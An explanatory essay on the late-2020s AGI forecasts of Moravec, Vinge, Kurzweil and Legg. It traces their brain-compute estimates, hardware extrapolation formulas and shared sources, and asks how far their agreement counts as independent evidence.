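# Late-2020s AGI dates from Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg: shared sources and how far they confirm one another

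## What did each of the four authors predict?

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Between 1988 and 2011, Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg published their own dates for machines as intelligent as people. People now often quote these together as four forecasts that agree on the late 2020s.

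Moravec is a roboticist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University. Vinge, who died in 2024, taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Kurzweil is an inventor known for machines that recognise text and speech, and he now works at Google. Legg is a computer scientist and the chief AGI scientist at DeepMind, an AI company he co-founded that is now part of Google.

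### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has several definitions, and a predicted date depends on which one is used. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do, and possibly more. To test for it, he would first require the machine to reach human performance on a very broad set of tests. People would then look for an ordinary mental task at which it still fails. If they could not find one even with effort, he would consider the machine an AGI for all practical purposes.

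The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, is older and narrower. A machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human being in a conversation by text. Turing did not specify how to run the test, so its difficulty can vary greatly. A few minutes with a casual questioner is much easier to pass than hours with an expert who knows where machines tend to slip.

Most of the four forecasts start from hardware. Engineers measure a computer's raw speed in elementary operations, such as additions, per second. One MIPS is a million instructions per second, and FLOP/s counts operations per second on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for scientific arithmetic. For scale, Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, estimated that a desktop computer with two high-end graphics cards ran at about 10^13 FLOP/s, and expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10^18 FLOP/s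 by 2020.

These forecasts rest on a trend loosely called Moore's law. Strictly, Moore's law describes the growing number of transistors that fit on a chip, while the forecasts depend on growth in the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), charts this price trend from 1939 to 2023 and argues that it goes back to the electromechanical calculators of the 1880s, long before the transistor. By his figures, computing power per dollar doubles about every sixteen months, and a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much of it as in 2005, after inflation. The two figures are consistent, since 11,200 is about thirteen and a half doublings, which take about eighteen years at that rate.

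Hardware parity is the point at which a computer of a stated price has as much raw computing power as a brain. Its date can be estimated by combining the trend in the price of computing with an estimate of how many operations per second the brain performs. The definition has to include a price because a government laboratory can afford such a computer decades before a household can. Reaching parity doesn't mean that anyone knows how to program the machine. Vinge thought the software would probably take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

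### The forecasts

Moravec predicted when computer hardware would match the power of the human brain. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he redid the estimate and expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. He gave no probability for that decade. He thought intelligence would not lag far behind the hardware, because AI programs had tended to improve at the pace at which researchers got faster computers.

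Vinge predicted the Singularity rather than AGI specifically. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he announced the approach of a point at which intelligences greater than ours take over driving progress and our old models of the future stop working. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four ways of getting there. Computers might "wake up" as superhuman intelligences, or large networks might do so together with their users. The interface between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biology might improve the human brain directly. Vinge suspected that amplifying human intelligence was much easier than building an artificial one. Any of the four would fulfill his forecast, so it could come true through enhanced humans, without AGI.

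In 1993 Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years, which means by 2023. Because the writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, Vinge also gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave no probabilities. The late 2020s are at the far end of that range, whose midpoint falls in 2017 or 2018. Vinge added that if single neurons compute far more than most people believed, hardware progress might level off early in the new century and no machine would ever wake up.

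Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. He repeated the date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he also predicted that the Singularity, by which he means the merging of human minds with AI, would come around 2045. He gave no probability for the 2029 date, but he bet money on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. They wrote their own rules for the test, which Kurzweil describes as much harder than other versions.

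Legg was the only one of the four to publish a probability distribution. In his annual predictions blog post at the end of 2009, he wrote that for ten years he had been predicting "roughly human level AGI" in 2025. When he tried to quantify his beliefs, 2025 was the mode, or single most likely year. The mean was 2028, because the probability he gave to the 2030s pulled the average later. His 90% region ran from 2018 to 2036.

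Two years later he left the forecast as it was and named its shape. Patel read the passage back to him in 2023: a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, provided that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell curve, so that the waiting time itself has a long tail on the late side. The median, the year by which the chance reaches one half, then lies between the mode and the mean, and one can work it out:

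median wait = (mode wait)^(1/3) × (mean wait)^(2/3)

Counted from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years away and the mean 16. The median is therefore about 15 years away, in 2027, and the same curve reaches 90% around 2036. In a written questionnaire in 2011, also answered on the assumption of no catastrophe, Legg had put the 50% point at 2028 and the 90% point at 2050. His median thus differed by only about a year between the two statements, while his 90% point differed by about fourteen. It is probably best to treat his numbers as an honest attempt to state his degree of belief, and not to rely on the tails.

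| Author | Stated in | Event | Date | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | A computer with the power of a human brain | Before 2010 for $10 million; by 2030 for $1,000 | No probability |
| Moravec | 1998 | The same, in cheap machines | The 2020s | No probability |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence by any of four routes | Within thirty years | "Surprised" if before 2005 or after 2030 |
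| Kurzweil | 1999 | A machine passes the Turing test | By 2029 | No probability |
| Legg | 2009 | "Roughly human level AGI" | Mode 2025, mean 2028 | 90% region 2018–2036 |
| Legg | 2011 (questionnaire) | Human-level machine intelligence | Median 2028 | 10% by 2018, 90% by 2050 |
| Legg | 2011 (blog post) | Human-level AGI | Mode 2025, mean 2028 | Log-normal distribution |

### Where the forecasts stand now

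Kurzweil has kept his date but broadened what he expects to happen. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him from the podcast *Moonshots*: "In 1999, I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029." In 1999 he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test. In a January 2026 episode of *Moonshots*, summarised by Ray Data Co (2026), he took AGI to mean expert-level performance across thousands of fields, together with the ability to combine insights from different ones. (The summary dates his first forecast to 1989; Kurzweil's own books say 1999.) The change in definition is smaller than it looks, because he argued in 2024 that a machine able to pass a strict Turing test would already be far beyond the best humans in most fields. It would have to hide how much it could do, he argued, since instant answers to every mathematical problem would give it away.

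Legg's event has moved the other way, or at least he has split it in two. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he told the mathematician Hannah Fry on DeepMind's podcast in December 2025 that there were even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028. He meant an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and composing symphonies. It would follow three to six years later, which means between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028.

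Frontier Voices, a site that profiles people in AI, credits Legg with sixteen years of consistency and says he gave the same 50% for minimal AGI in 2009. This slightly overstates the match, because in his 2009 post Legg wrote of "roughly human level AGI" and gave 2028 as a mean, not as the even-odds year. Still, minimal AGI is very close to the definition he gave Patel in 2023, when he also put the chance by 2028 at 50%, and the year has clearly stayed the same.

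In September 2026 Legg again held to his estimate of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. OpenAI had released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had declared that the AGI era had begun. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Legg disagreed, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report on a *Financial Times* story. He thought Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own definition of AGI, a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. In 2009 he had predicted that sceptics would deny the arrival of AGI when it came.

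A forecaster who still gives 50% for the same date as that date approaches has become more confident. Under Legg's 2011 log-normal curve, assuming only that AGI had not arrived by September 2026, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2028 is about 30%. Giving 50% at that point for roughly the same event is considerably more confident than the curve allows. The natural explanation is that Legg has seen AI improve since 2011. His recent statements therefore draw on evidence that nobody had in 1999 or 2011, even though the year he gives is the same.

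### Four pieces of evidence or one?

Whether four people naming roughly the same years is better evidence than one person naming them depends on how the four arrived at their dates. In §265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein compares checking one memory against another that is no better founded to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. The copies would agree even if a story were false, because they came off the same press. A different newspaper with its own reporter at the scene could help confirm the story.

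The four forecasters read each other's work. Vinge's 1993 essay cites Moravec's estimate of the time left until hardware parity, and Legg told Patel that he first formed his beliefs around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In a comment on Legg's 2009 post, Carl Shulman asked how he could put 90% on so narrow a window when other people with comparable knowledge disagreed. Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and also thought about the exponential growth of computing, and that those he had asked had roughly similar estimates. He added that there was quite likely a selection bias, both in whom he asked and in who took up all these subjects.

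The four authors dated different events and each added some reasoning of his own, so their forecasts are not simply copies of one another. But they drew on shared source material, and some may have done much more work on it than others. How much the later forecasts add depends on how much of that material their authors checked for themselves. Where they relied on it unchecked, any error in it would shift their dates in the same direction. For example, several of the dates would be too early if matching the brain took far more computing power than Moravec supposed.

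## How does an estimate of the brain's computing power become a date?

Moravec came to the question in the 1970s as a doctoral student at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where he was building a robot that found its way with a camera. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), the preface to his book *Robot*, he recalled that the laboratory's computer took seconds to touch every point in an image of a million points, minutes to find a few extended patterns, and hours to match the views from two eyes. Human vision does far more every tenth of a second. Moravec concluded that computers were too slow by an enormous factor, and he tried to estimate it.

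He combined that factor with the price trend to estimate when hardware would match the brain's computing power. To get a date for intelligent machines, he also assumed that AI improves about as fast as the computers its researchers use.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because he wanted nervous tissue whose job engineers had already learned to program. In his 1998 paper, he described it as about 100 million neurons that send their results to the brain along the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, so the whole retina makes about a million detections at a time, about ten times a second.

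Robot vision programs detect edges and movement too, and from long experience Moravec knew roughly what this cost: about 100 computer instructions per detection.

1,000,000 detections × 10 times per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The human brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which he took to be 100,000 times that of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina does, then:

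10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS

The figure for the retina has decent support, since people understand what the retina does and have written programs that do something similar. Scaling it up to the whole brain is much less certain. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called this step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges." The factor of 100,000 is also rounded up generously. The retina he described in 1998 was less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so the brain is at least 30,000 times as large. In 2000 he counted only the layer of circuitry, two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, which makes the brain about 50,000 times as large.

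The estimate is for doing the brain's job, which may take much less computing than simulating the brain cell by cell. 10^14 instructions per second divided among 100 billion neurons is 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire a thousand precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons.

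In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson et al., 1998), Paul Hughes suggested that protein structures inside each neuron might also compute, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had compared the output of the whole retina with that of a program, rather than starting from neurons, so his estimate already included any computation inside the retina's cells. This seems right, unless the retina produces some further result that nobody has noticed.

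Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, had the more serious worry that the cortex, a dense three-dimensional network, might compute much more in the same space than the retina, which is flat, regular and highly optimised. He also thought the estimate should scale with the number of neurons. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which by Moravec's method would give only 10^12 to 10^13 operations per second. (Sandberg wrote that this correction would raise the estimate, which appears to be a slip.) But when he counted the signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex, he got 10^16.

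Moravec defended scaling from the retina to the brain by volume. A given amount of tissue takes about the same resources to build and feed whether it forms one large neuron or two small ones, so he expected evolution to get as much computing as it could out of each unit of volume. He admitted that the retina might be unrepresentative in either direction. Evolution may have packed it unusually tightly with computation because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, which would make his figure for the brain too high. Or the need to be transparent may have limited how much the retina could compute, which would make the figure too low.

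Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, examining 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs use about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so he took the close match as support. This check alone would hardly persuade me, because nobody had measured that efficiency, and a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

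Merkle's estimates come from the year after *Mind Children*. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, tried three methods:

- **Synapses.** About 10^15 connections between neurons, each working about ten times a second, give 10^16 operations per second.
- **The retina.** Merkle put the retina at 10^10 operations per second, because he assumed a hundred rounds of computation a second where Moravec assumed ten. Scaling by the number of nerve cells gave 10^12 to 10^14 for the brain.
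- **Energy.** The brain runs on about 25 watts, of which Merkle allowed 10 for useful computing. Moving a nerve impulse one millimetre takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules, so the brain can pay for at most 2 × 10^15 such steps a second. He reckoned that a signal passes about one synapse per millimetre, which makes this a ceiling on synapse operations too.

Merkle concluded that the brain's raw power lies between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. Moravec's 1988 and 1998 figures both fall in that range, but Merkle's retina method is hardly independent of Moravec's work. Merkle cited *Mind Children* and thanked Moravec for his comments. He credited his figures for the retina's computations to Tom Binford, whom Moravec had also thanked for help in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). Merkle's energy calculation does not draw on robot vision, so it is the more useful check, but it gives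 only an upper limit, and a synapse operation involves less work than the additions in the retina method.

### Does intelligence keep pace with hardware?

Moravec's evidence that AI progress depends on computing power was mostly historical. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the machines that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, attributed this to shrinking budgets. AI researchers used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million ones in the 1970s, $100,000 ones in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. Their spending per computer fell about as fast as the price of computing.

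By 1990, 1 MIPS cost only $1,000, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper. The power available to each AI program then doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998. Programs began to read printed text and recognise speech, and robot vehicles drove long distances. According to Moravec, 1 MIPS is enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to track a complicated grey patch, and 100 MIPS to follow a road.

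John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford laboratory and was Moravec's adviser, thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that AI lacked theory. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec writes that McCarthy joked it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) treated more computing power as neither necessary nor sufficient for human-level AI. He wrote that existing computers, programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would be adequate even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. Still, he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

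Moravec had written that most AI problems had known brute-force solutions that computers were too slow to run. McCarthy called this "simply false" and proposed a test. He argued that a slow computer can do the same calculation as a fast one given more time, so if brute force could solve vision, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it. By Moravec's figures, the laboratory's computer could fully process a million-point image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer computer would need about nine hours.

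Moravec (1978) gives a partial answer in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. His robot's program took several minutes to process each image, and he often needed tens of images to see whether a change had helped. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so each trial would have taken days or weeks. Faster computers would let researchers try more ideas, which is a good reason to want them but a weaker claim than the one McCarthy attacked. If researchers still have to find the right programs by experiment, they may need many years after the hardware arrives.

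McCarthy didn't dispute the price trend. When Harvard University Press asked his opinion of *Mind Children*, he recommended publishing it and called its extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate" (McCarthy 1986, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*). He and Moravec disagreed about what the extra power would achieve. In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec (2000) granted that the claim that hardware was already sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning, but he thought it "preposterous for sensing," because sounds and images alone come to megabytes a second.

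The economist Robin Hanson asked whether Moravec's examples were typical. Progress had tracked computer speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need so much computing. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect faster machines to speed up progress there. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge. Pressed further, he agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly more computing power. He maintained only that computing power set the pace under the conditions of the time.

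The thirty years at 1 MIPS don't settle the matter, since we would expect slow progress on unchanging hardware whether AI lacked computing power or theory. The 1990s are better evidence because the hardware changed, but as Hanson points out, the gains came largely in fields that people already thought were short of computing power. Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, offered a counterexample in Japan's Fifth Generation project, which he said had produced little despite its emphasis on how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform.

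### The formula

In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec reasoned from a small model. A standard computer does 100 MIPS in year 1, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The gap is a factor of a million, or about twenty doublings, so AI arrives in year 20, as soon as the standard computer is powerful enough. Firing half the researchers and spending their salaries on computers for the rest would bring this forward to year 19, if the remaining half could make all the same discoveries. With only ten researchers, each using a $10 million-a-year supercomputer, the hardware would be ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

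The same calculation works for any set of figures:

parity year = start year + doubling time × log2(brain-compute estimate ÷ starting power)

The starting power is what a computer of the chosen price can do in the start year. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the brain's estimated power divided by the starting power. For example, the best personal computers of 1999 did about 10^9 operations per second. If the brain does 10^14, matching it requires a 100,000-fold increase, or 16.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 18 months, that is about 25 years, so a personal computer would match the brain's estimated power in 2024.

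The table gives the parity year for three brain-compute estimates and three doubling times. The largest estimate, 2 × 10^16, is Kurzweil's and comes from a count of synapses.

| Brain-compute estimate (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 13.3 | 2012 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 10^14 | 16.6 | 2016 | 2024 | 2032 |
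| 2 × 10^16 | 24.3 | 2023 | 2035 | 2048 |

A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power adds or removes only 3.3 doublings. That shifts the date by 3.3 years if computing power doubles every 12 months, 5 years at 18 months and 6.6 years at 24 months. Moravec's rounding of the brain's size, by a factor of two or three, shifts the date by a few years at most.

The doubling time matters much more than the brain-compute estimate, because it multiplies the whole wait. With an estimate of 10^14, lengthening the doubling time from 12 to 24 months moves parity from 2016 to 2032. With a 12-month doubling time, the same delay would require a brain-compute estimate 100,000 times higher.

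People who disagree widely about the brain can therefore arrive at nearly the same date. Suppose one forecaster estimates the brain at 10^13 operations per second and assumes a 24-month doubling time, another uses 10^14 and 18 months, and a third uses 2 × 10^16 and 12 months. Their estimates of the brain differ by up to a factor of 2,000, but their dates are 2026, 2024 and 2023. Their agreement on the date is little evidence that any of them is right about the brain.

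Forecasters could reasonably disagree about the doubling time. Moravec estimated that it was two years for several decades after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) plotted how much computing $1,000 bought from 1900 onwards, and the curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster could extend the latest slope, use a longer average, or expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. Moravec saw, if anything, a hint of further acceleration in the chart. Its data for 1987 to 1994 came from a computer architecture class at New York University.

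The date depends partly on the assumed price of the machine, which determines its starting computing power. If computing power rises in proportion to spending, a $10 million computer starts with 10,000 times the power of a $1,000 one. That lead equals 13.3 doublings, or almost 27 years if each doubling takes 24 months. Moravec preferred the cheaper machine because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to do what millions of people could already do. But Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, wrote an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec presents *Mind Children* as a prediction of strong AI around 2010, which is the book's date for supercomputer hardware.

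The date also depends on the kind of machine. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who commented on the 1998 paper, guessed that less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS for chess and other tasks. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take five more doublings, so at one doubling a year, computers would have matched the brain's estimated computing power in 2003. Moravec replied that the advantage of specialised hardware might not last, since ordinary processors tended to catch up.

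### Why Moravec's date hardly moved

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998. According to his 2004 retrospective, the date for a cheap machine with that much power was nevertheless about 2020 or 2030 in the 1988 version of his estimate and about 2030 in the 1998 version.

| Estimate | How Moravec reached it | Operations per second | Machine | When |
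|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors | About ten years, with a crash programme |
| 1988 | The retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10^13 | $1,000 in the book, $10,000 in his later accounts | By 2030 in the book, 2020 or 2030 in the 2004 account |
| 1998 | The retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | $1,000 | The 2020s in the paper, about 2030 in the 2004 account |

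Moravec made the earliest estimate in a 1976 essay. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, for a total of 40 × 10^12 bits per second. By the same measure, this was about a million times the power of his laboratory's PDP-10. The PDP-10 ran at about 1 MIPS, so a million of them would do about 10^12 operations per second.

By 1988 he had turned to the retina, which he put at 10^9 operations per second both then and in 1998. His estimate for the whole brain rose from 10^13 to 10^14 only because he switched from scaling by neuron count to scaling by volume. He did so because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. By his 1998 figures, the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, so counting neurons would have given only 10^12.

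A tenfold increase in the estimate should have delayed parity by 3.3 doublings. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) still assumed a thousandfold improvement every twenty years, or a doubling every two years, so the delay would have been almost seven years. Faster progress in computing offset this delay. In 1997 a personal computer did about 100 MIPS. From that starting point, the old estimate of 10^13 and the old two-year doubling time give 2030. Raising the estimate to 10^14 pushes the date back to 2037, but shortening the doubling time to 18 months brings it forward to 2027, and 12 months would make it 2017. Moravec's "2020s" lies between the results for the two faster rates.

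In the preface to *Robot*, however, Moravec wrote that faster growth had only "partially offset" the greater difficulty. By that account, humanlike performance was forty years away in both 1988 and 1998, so the date had slipped from 2028 to 2038. The 2038 date is for humanlike performance, while the paper's date in the 2020s is for the hardware.

The price of the machine is less certain. Moravec wrote in the preface and the 2004 retrospective that *Mind Children* had been about $10,000 computers. If so, his switch to a $1,000 machine in 1998 made the target harder to reach, because it required ten times the computing power for a tenth of the money, or a hundred times as much per dollar. Faster progress would then have had to make up for 6.6 doublings, or about thirteen years at the old rate.

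But in *Mind Children* Moravec predicts the necessary power "in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030," and a review by Street Tech reports the same price. He seems to have misremembered the book, although $10,000 fits his assumptions better. In the mid-1980s a $10,000 workstation did about 1 MIPS, and doubling every two years would have taken it to 10^13 operations per second by about 2032. A $1,000 machine with a tenth of the power would have needed until about 2038. Whichever price he intended, anyone who took the forecast from the book took a price of $1,000 and a date of 2030.

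## What did Vinge and Kurzweil take from Moravec?

Vinge took the price trend from *Mind Children*, along with an estimate of how many years remained until hardware parity. Kurzweil took less from Moravec at first. His estimate of the brain's computing power was 2,000 times the one in *Mind Children*, and he reached it by another method. By 2005, however, he was using Moravec's data on computers and retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power.

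### Vinge's dates

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve in the last few decades." He based his thirty-year forecast "largely on this trend" and cited Moravec's *Mind Children* for the trend. The version he published in *Whole Earth Review* that winter omits "largely", which makes the forecast look like a pure extrapolation of hardware. Both versions give one other reason for confidence, that there were several ways to create superhuman intelligence. This makes the event more likely but gives little indication of when it would happen.

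Vinge also needed an estimate of the brain's computing power to turn the trend into a date, and he gave none of his own. But later in the essay he described an August 1992 workshop, "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of parallel supercomputers. Vinge, who knew of the workshop through a personal communication from Kurt Thearling, reported that most participants agreed with Moravec's estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away. He again cited *Mind Children* for that estimate.

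The workshop's range of ten to forty years, counted from 1992, runs from 2002 to 2032. Vinge's range, 2005 to 2030, is two or three years shorter at each end. He may have derived it from the workshop's, though he never said so. He could also have taken it from the book's dates of 2010 for a supercomputer and 2030 for a personal computer. Those dates are eighteen and thirty-eight years after 1992, so the workshop's range may have been meant to cover both machines. In either case, the estimate of the time to parity is Moravec's.

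The workshop independently supports Moravec only if the participants had worked out the brain's computing power for themselves, rather than reading the book and finding its estimate reasonable. Vinge reported only that they agreed. He also remarked that, as the workshop's title suggests, they had little sympathy for arguments against machine intelligence.

The participants disagreed widely about the size of the gap, and Vinge's dates fit the majority's view. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. At the rate Moravec then assumed, a thousandfold every twenty years, the largest computers would match the brain by about 2012. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. They cited papers by Michael Conrad and colleagues and by Steen Rasmussen and colleagues, the second of which modelled computation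 in the protein skeleton inside a neuron. If this minority was right, the hardware of 1992 might have been short by a factor of 10^10. Closing that gap would take about 67 years at Moravec's rate, until 2059, and Vinge expected the trend to end long before then.

Moravec was more cautious than Vinge. Both were invited speakers at the 1993 symposium, and their papers appear in its proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). Moravec estimated that the average computer of the day had a millionth of human ability in perception and movement. At his rate, a millionfold improvement would take forty years, until 2033, though he said only "less than fifty years." He expected robots to be perhaps as smart as monkeys in the 2020s and to reason like people in the 2030s. He expected their successors to be able to replace people in every essential task only after 2050.

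Vinge would therefore have been surprised if superhuman intelligence had not arrived by the end of the decade in which Moravec expected robots with monkey-level intelligence. The two men started from the same book, but their predictions were at least ten years apart. This is partly because Moravec was describing robots that industry would make in large numbers, while Vinge's prediction required only one superhuman intelligence anywhere, perhaps on a very expensive machine.

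Vinge's range ends in 2030, oddly, since he expected the software to arrive later than the hardware. If parity might come as late as 2032, a range for AI alone should run well past 2030. He must have been relying on an early date for parity, presumably the one for supercomputers, or on a route that didn't need parity. That route may have been people with enhanced minds, who would also fulfil his forecast.

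Moravec and Vinge also shared a panel at the symposium. The moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge answered that the developers of the largest systems were moving away from writing every step themselves. They let existing tools produce partial solutions and selected among the results, so they might one day build a mind they did not understand. Moravec agreed and gave an example from robotics. In the 1970s researchers wrote vision programs by hand and adjusted a few settings at the end. By 1993 they had about a hundred times the computing power, and the best programs had several thousand settings, which another program tuned by trying possibilities.

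This is a better argument for a short lag than Moravec's historical comparison of AI progress with computer speed, because it explains how faster hardware could help produce the software. It also means Moravec and Vinge agreed about software as well as hardware. If this kind of search had turned out to need a further insight that nobody had, both would have been too optimistic for the same reason.

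### What Vinge brought himself

Vinge had the idea of the Singularity well before he had a date for it. In 2003 he told the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the first story he sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), was about amplifying intelligence and touched on some of the consequences. He first used the word "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, held at Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's university.

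Vinge's first article on the Singularity appeared in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, five years before *Mind Children*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the main passage, which begins, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." Vinge gave no year there, but he wrote that an author who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. That suggests he expected superhuman intelligence within a century. Ten years later, after *Mind Children* had come out, he expected it within thirty years.

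Vinge told Blaschke that people who think about technical progress run into the idea of the Singularity "for the most part independently." His own case fits, since he said he discovered I. J. Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine rather than starting from it. But people can reach an idea independently and still take its date from a common source, and Vinge's footnotes give a single book as the source for both the trend and the time to parity.

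Vinge added the routes to the Singularity that do not require a machine mind. He thought these were easier because they build on human beings, in whom evolution has already solved the hardest problems. In 1993 he thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Of the projects he suggested, using the Internet as a combined human and machine tool was advancing fastest, and he thought it might bring about the Singularity first.

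These routes benefit from better hardware, but none of them requires a computer as powerful as a brain. So a large error in Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power would delay one of Vinge's routes but not necessarily the others. Vinge's forecast is therefore more robust than a forecast of AGI, but less useful as evidence about when AGI will arrive.

When Vinge annotated the essay in 2003, he kept its dates and wrote, "I still think this time-range statement is reasonable." He gave no new calculation, although Moravec had since raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and had found faster growth in computing. Vinge did add what he now considered the strongest argument against the Singularity, which was that people might have enough hardware and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He summed this up in a half-joking law that the maximum possible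 effectiveness of a software system grows with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware.

software effectiveness = constant × log(hardware effectiveness)

Under this law, each doubling of the hardware adds the same fixed amount to what the software can do. Twenty doublings make the hardware a million times more powerful but improve the software by only twenty equal steps. We could then infer very little from hardware parity about when to expect an intelligent machine. Vinge said the two most important trends to watch were progress with large software projects and the use of biological models in highly parallel systems. Taking the objection seriously would probably mean extending the late end of the range, but Vinge kept it at 2030.

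Moravec in turn took up Vinge's idea. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and assumed that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed:

V = e^W

When a constant number of people do the research unaided, W grows steadily and V grows exponentially, as e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law. When computers do all the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed. Taking that rate as equal to V, which is only a choice of units, and solving the equation gives:

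V = 1/(T − t)

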